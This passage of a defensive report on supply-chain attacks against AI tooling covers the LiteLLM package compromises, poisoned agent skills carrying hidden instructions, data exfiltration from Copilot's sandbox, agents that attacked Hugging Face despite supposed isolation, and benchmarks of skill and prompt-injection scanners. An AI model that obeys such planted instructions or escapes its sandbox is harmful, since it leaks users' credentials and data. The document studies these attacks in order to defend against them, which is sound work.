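LiteLLM also had a chance to notice the October attacker before he published anything. Zanki (2026), in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain*, reports that Socket found jobs designed to steal secrets had run in LiteLLM's repository on 10 October. An alert whenever a new branch starts a job with access to secrets could have given the company 11 days to respond. The alerts would have had to go outside GitHub, because the attacker deleted the job records within minutes.

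### Pinned versions

Pinning means telling the installer to fetch one exact version of a package, preferably with its checksum, instead of the newest. It has some of the best evidence of any practice here. According to LiteLLM, the March attack did not affect users of its official Docker image, which pinned its packages. But LiteLLM's own pipeline fetched Trivy without pinning a version, so it got the malicious one.

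Pinning software to a chosen version protects users only if the reference they pin can't be moved to different code. TeamPCP moved Trivy's version labels to malicious code, and in October LiteLLM's "latest" Docker label pointed to a malicious image. Anyone who had pinned an earlier image by its checksum would have kept using that image.

Pinned software becomes outdated, however. A company that pinned LiteLLM 1.83.0 after the March attack would have had a copy free of malicious code but with a serious database flaw. Someone has to review and update each pin, and when they update it, the company is as exposed as anyone else who installs a new version.

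### What a one-day wait would have avoided

A cooldown makes that day safer by excluding newly released versions. Even a short one could have blocked the malicious version in the October attack, which PyPI offered for 104 minutes. The Vanguard USA reports roughly 49,000 downloads, or about 470 a minute.

A company with a one-day cooldown could not have installed version 1.107.0 until 11:39 the next morning, more than 22 hours after PyPI blocked it. If everyone had followed that rule, almost none of the 49,000 downloads would have happened. The exceptions would be downloads by security companies and mirror sites, which copy new packages immediately and may account for an unknown share of the total.

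Faster removal could have prevented many of the downloads. Upwind reported the attack 27 minutes after the upload, and the block came 77 minutes later. If the same download rate held throughout, there were about 12,700 downloads before the report and 36,300 between the report and the block.

A cooldown on Python packages would not have protected someone who restarted a server that used the "latest" Docker image. Companies need a separate rule for each way they receive software, and not every tool offers one.

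In *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (2025), security engineer William Woodruff tested the idea on ten older attacks on open-source software. He estimated how long each one had to reach users. Eight had less than a week, so a seven-day cooldown would have stopped them, and a fourteen-day cooldown would have stopped nine. The tenth, a backdoor in the file compression tool XZ Utils, went unnoticed for about five weeks in 2024.

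Woodruff's sample is small and informal, counts the two stages of the Ultralytics attack separately, and can include only attacks that somebody discovered. Still, later attacks on AI tools mostly fit his finding. The malicious versions of LiteLLM, Cline and Mistral's package were all gone within a day. Amazon Q's lasted six days, so a seven-day wait would have been just long enough. But codexui-android sent out login tokens for about a month, and Urban VPN's extension copied conversations for five months, so neither a one-day nor a seven-day wait would have helped in those cases.

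### Two objections to waiting

Waiting also delays security fixes, which can be dangerous when attackers move as fast as they did with LiteLLM's database flaw. Exempting these fixes avoids the problem, and Dependabot, GitHub's update tool, already exempts them from its cooldown. The exemption depends on a published advisory that identifies the fix, so an attacker who could forge an advisory would get past the wait.

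The waiting period also starts when a version is released, rather than when the advisory is published. LiteLLM released the database fix before it announced the flaw, so part of the wait would already have passed by the time of the announcement. The private registry that LiteLLM described gives some organisations a longer head start.

Another weakness of the rule is that it can delay fixes for ordinary bugs. Version 1.100.0 of LiteLLM, which became the stable release in early September, had a memory fault that repeatedly crashed one customer's gateways. LiteLLM fixed it in version 1.100.1 on 9 September. Under a seven-day rule, an installer would have accepted the faulty version a few days later while still rejecting the fix as too new. Cooldowns work against malware because the registry withdraws malicious versions, but versions with ordinary bugs usually stay available.

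The second objection is that nobody will find the malware if everybody waits. This would be a serious problem if discovery depended on victims, as it partly did in March. A developer noticed the attack only because a bug in the malware crashed his computer, and Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* concludes that this was lucky.

Security companies, however, scan new packages as soon as they appear, so they can detect malware without waiting for victims. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* reports that several of them spotted the October release within six minutes. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* says the company's scanner blocked the March versions within seconds. Sonatype sells that scanner, and the blocking protected only its customers until PyPI acted. Still, both accounts suggest that scanners would keep finding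 this kind of malware if ordinary users waited to install new releases. Malware that stays dormant, or that looks like error reporting as codexui-android's did, is more likely to remain undetected past the waiting period.

### Isolation and outgoing connections

Isolation means running a program where it can reach few files and credentials besides its own. October's malware searched for browser passwords, server keys and logins to coding assistants. It would have found few of these on a separate machine that ran only the gateway, but it would still have found the provider keys, which a gateway needs to work. Isolation therefore reduces the loss but does not prevent it, and it requires extra machines and is somewhat less convenient.

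Isolation can also fail. Researchers got data out of Copilot's sandbox twice in 2026, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be in an isolated environment. The best measurements come from Qu and colleagues' experiments on poisoned skills, in which the same Claude model ran far fewer malicious payloads under a program with permission checks. Those checks decide what an agent may do, which is a weaker control than a separate machine.

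Limits on outgoing connections can stop stolen data from leaving. They suit an AI gateway well, because it needs to contact only a few AI providers and internal systems. In October the malware sent its data to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own. A list of approved addresses would have blocked this unless somebody had mistaken the address for the real one and approved it. The malware's second part looked for instructions on GitHub, which many companies have to allow.

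Lists of approved sites failed in the Nx attack because they allowed GitHub, where the malware uploaded the stolen secrets. They failed in the same way when data left Copilot through Teams and Bing.

Malwarebytes accidentally got a more favourable result when the Teramind installer from the fake Zoom page quit because it couldn't reach its server. A rule that blocks unknown addresses could have the same effect on an office laptop, but it would also break many ordinary websites. Blocking known monitoring services by name would be less disruptive, but it would miss products such as Net Monitor that report to a server the attacker chooses.

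When an assistant reads text written by outsiders, restricting the ways it can send data out removes one of Willison's three conditions for data theft. The repeated leaks from Copilot show how hard it is to find all of those ways.

### Permissions, grants and installers

Narrower permissions would have changed several of these incidents. LiteLLM's agents, Amazon Q's builds and Nx's title-checking job all had more permissions than they needed. A separate account with limited rights takes some work to set up, and when it can't do something, people tend to widen its rights and forget to narrow them again.

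The intruder in Vercel's breach could read customers' ordinary settings but not those marked "sensitive". Both kinds were in the same systems during the same attack, so the difference is good evidence that the restriction protected the sensitive settings.

The Vercel breach began when an employee gave account access to a product the company hadn't bought. Google Workspace lets administrators block such access until they approve the product. An employee who tried to connect a new note-taker would then see a request form, and someone in IT would ask why the app needed the entire mailbox. Reviewing these requests takes staff time, and an overworked reviewer may approve everything.

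Approval would not have stopped the Drift thefts, because the customers had chosen Drift deliberately. Restricting where a token works can help then. Okta, which sells sign-in software, said in September 2025 that someone had tried a stolen Drift token on its Salesforce account and failed, because the account accepted connections only from approved network addresses. Okta is the only source for this, and it benefits from the story.

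The most direct defence against repurposed monitoring software is to let only approved programs run. The rule should identify a program by its publisher's signature rather than its name, because the criminals renamed Teramind's installer as Zoom and an intruder in one of the Huntress cases disguised Net Monitor as OneDrive. A company that doesn't use Teramind could block everything Teramind signs. A company that uses it could approve its own installation and look for copies that report to a different account, which would be easier once Teramind ties each installer to one customer.

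The rule is weakest on administrators' computers, where the Kickidler and Controlio intrusions began. Administrators often have exemptions because they regularly install unusual tools, and an intruder with an administrator's rights may be able to add exemptions. A company's rule also does not protect home computers, such as one used by a job applicant who gets a link to a fake interview.

### How well scanners detect malicious skills

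Scanning has the most detailed tests, although they cover skills and not packages such as LiteLLM. *MalSkillBench* compares nine skill scanners in 12 configurations. The test set has 3,944 malicious skills, of which 703 came from ClawHub and 27 from the scanners' own test files. The researchers generated the other 3,214 with a language model whose refusals they had removed.

To check that a generated skill was malicious, the researchers gave it to a coding agent in a sealed container and recorded file, program and network activity. A language model judged cases that left no such traces. Some of the "runtime-verified" labels are less certain than the term suggests, because a skill with hidden instructions also counted as verified if the agent noticed them and refused to follow them. For comparison, the researchers used the 4,000 most downloaded skills on ClawHub that had passed its screening.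 They assumed that these skills were harmless, so a few apparent false alarms may be correct detections.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Real ClawHub attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 98.4% | 937 (23.4%) | Not stated |
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 1,465 (36.6%) | 98.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 620 (15.5%) | 74.0% |
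| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 82 (2.1%) | 77.2% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 4 (0.1%) | 87.9% |

The scanners that detected the largest number of malicious skills also flagged the largest number of harmless ones. Installing a helper program can be a normal step or an attack, and scanners that use a model to assess intent often can't distinguish the two. Scanners that look for known malicious files make fewer such mistakes but miss anything new.

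VirusTotal does far better on the real attacks because 609 of the 703 deliver malware through an outside program, and it detects 99.3 per cent of those. Two accounts uploaded 81 per cent of the real malicious skills, so the result mostly measures performance against one kind of campaign. The test also took place after ClawHavoc became public, when antivirus companies had probably added its files to their lists, so it doesn't show that VirusTotal would have caught those files on the first day.

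In the paper's detailed results, Sentry scores 97.6 per cent on hidden instructions, although the abstract says that the best scanner "collapses" on them. That description better fits scanners such as AI-Infra-Guard, which falls from 99.2 per cent on malicious code to 74.8 per cent on malicious instructions.

The researchers also tested general tools for scanning packages and detecting prompt injection. Datadog's package scanner, GuardDog, raised only 49 false alarms but caught just 15.4 per cent of the malicious skills. Attention Tracker, a prompt injection detector, flagged every skill, whether malicious or harmless.

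*SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-step scanner meant to reduce false alarms. The scanner first compares a skill with 530 suspicious patterns, such as a reference to a file of cloud passwords, and passes any skill that matches none. It sends the text around any match to a language model, which classifies the skill as dangerous or safe. About two-thirds of skills never reach the model, so the check takes 0.8 seconds on average and uses 77 per cent less text than sending every file whole.

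The researchers tested the detector on 1,500 real skills that they presumed harmless and 150 malicious ones written by hand. It caught 76.9 per cent of the malicious skills and flagged 1.13 per cent of the presumed harmless ones. The patterns alone caught 90 per cent of the malicious skills but flagged 27.1 per cent of the presumed harmless ones, so adding the model removed most of the false alarms but also lost some real detections. Three runs on the same files produced 7, 24 and 20 false alarms.

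These figures are for attackers who don't know about SkillGate. An attacker who did could read its public list of patterns and avoid them all, and the skill would then pass without the model checking it. When SkillGate checks an installation, it reads only the package's text documents, so it could miss harmful code in a separate script.

Cisco's scanner caught 92.7 per cent of malicious skills in *MalSkillBench* but only 18 per cent in the test by Yang and colleagues, although it used the same language model in both. The two studies tested different files, and Yang and colleagues counted only the scanner's most severe warnings, which also cut its false alarms to 0.73 per cent. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scanner's setting and the test files.

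Both studies also use samples with a far higher share of malicious skills than most registries have. In a registry of 100,000 skills with 160 malicious ones, about the share that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed, Sentry's rates would give 157 correct alarms and about 23,400 false ones. SkillGate's would give 123 correct alarms and about 1,130 false ones. Fewer than 1 in 100 of Sentry's alarms would be correct, compared with about 1 in 10 of SkillGate's. A registry could have people review SkillGate's alarms, but it would still publish the 37 malicious skills that SkillGate missed.

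### Buying, notice and recovery

A component list names the packages and models inside a product. It helps a company find out quickly whether it has the affected part, though it doesn't block an attack. When the worm reached Mistral's package in May, for example, LiteLLM could tell customers that its gateway didn't contain that package. The list has to describe what is running. Menow's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 compromis* points out that an entry such as "latest" doesn't show which Docker image a server started in October. To find out, the company needs the launch history and the image's exact identifier.

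Buyers can also question a vendor before signing. General questions about security tend to produce general assurances, so it is better to ask about the failures that have already happened:

- Which credentials for our accounts do you store, and can we cancel them without your help?
- Could someone with one stolen account change the rules for approving a release?
- How do you confirm that an exposed key no longer works?
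- Which outside companies receive data about our staff?
- Can a trial customer install your software invisibly?

A vendor's answers about security are only as reliable as the evidence for them. LiteLLM had an up-to-date audit report while its leaked key still worked. A buyer might have learned more by asking for the record of a recent key replacement, though most small customers can't insist on seeing one.

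Telling staff exactly what the company records is the main protection against misuse by the employer. It may also help expose misuse by criminals, because an employee who knows which tools are approved has reason to report any others. But this doesn't protect against a recorder that nobody can see, and it doesn't give staff a real chance to refuse to be recorded.

When prevention fails, the usual mistake is to remove the malicious program and stop there. Menow notes that uninstalling LiteLLM leaves the thief's copies of the keys working. It also warns that running pip, Python's standard installer, could start the October malware again, since pip itself runs on Python. A response plan for such a case should therefore have these steps:

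1. Stop the malware without starting the affected software.
2. Rebuild the computer or container from a clean copy.
3. Replace every credential the computer could reach, including those of other services.
4. Search the records of those accounts for use by strangers.

According to Martin, the attacker in the October incident was testing stolen Amazon credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload. That was less than three hours after PyPI blocked the release. A company that first had to work out which keys its gateway held would probably have been too late, so companies need a list of reachable credentials beforehand. Keeping the list current is tedious, and changing dozens of keys in an afternoon can interrupt the business.

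### Official guidance and reporting duties

In March 2026 the US National Security Agency and allied agencies, including New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, issued guidance on AI supply chains. They advise organisations to apply ordinary supplier checks to every part of an AI product, including its data and models, and to verify what they download. The October attack supports their warning about the limits of checksums. The guidance cites research on particular threats but doesn't measure how many attacks its advice would prevent.

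OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes widely used lists of software risks, released its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. The list includes hijacked goals, misused tools, excessive privileges, compromised components and poisoned memory, and OWASP advises giving an agent no more autonomy than its task requires. Real cases exist for most of these. EchoLeak is an example of a hijacked goal, and LiteLLM's owner token is an example of excessive privilege. Other entries, such as failures that spread between cooperating agents, have much less evidence from actual attacks. Experts chose and ranked the entries, so the order doesn't measure how often each problem occurs.

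Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and devices sold in the EU to tell a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, when attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. They must also report severe incidents that affect the product's security, such as an attack that puts malicious code into it.

| Report | Exploited flaw | Severe incident |
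|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after learning of it | 24 hours after learning of it |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after learning of it | 72 hours after learning of it |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix is available | One month after the fuller notification |

The maker must also inform affected users. The Act's wider security requirements, which include a component list for each product, apply from December 2027.

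The October LiteLLM release came six weeks after the reporting duties began and seems to be the kind of incident they cover, if LiteLLM counts as a maker selling in the EU. Mandatory reporting might have made little difference in that case, because the company told the public the same day. It could help more when a vendor would otherwise stay silent. It would not necessarily have helped Context.ai's users, since the reporting deadline is counted from when a company learns of the problem, and Context.ai took a month to realise that the intruder had probably copied users' tokens. The Act also excludes most services that run entirely on a vendor's own computers.

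Repurposing is harder to fit into these rules. Teramind said nobody had breached its systems, and a criminal who renames a genuine installer hasn't necessarily exploited a flaw or added malicious code to the product. A vendor in that position may have no duty under the Act to report the misuse, even if it can see from its own records whom the criminal was watching.
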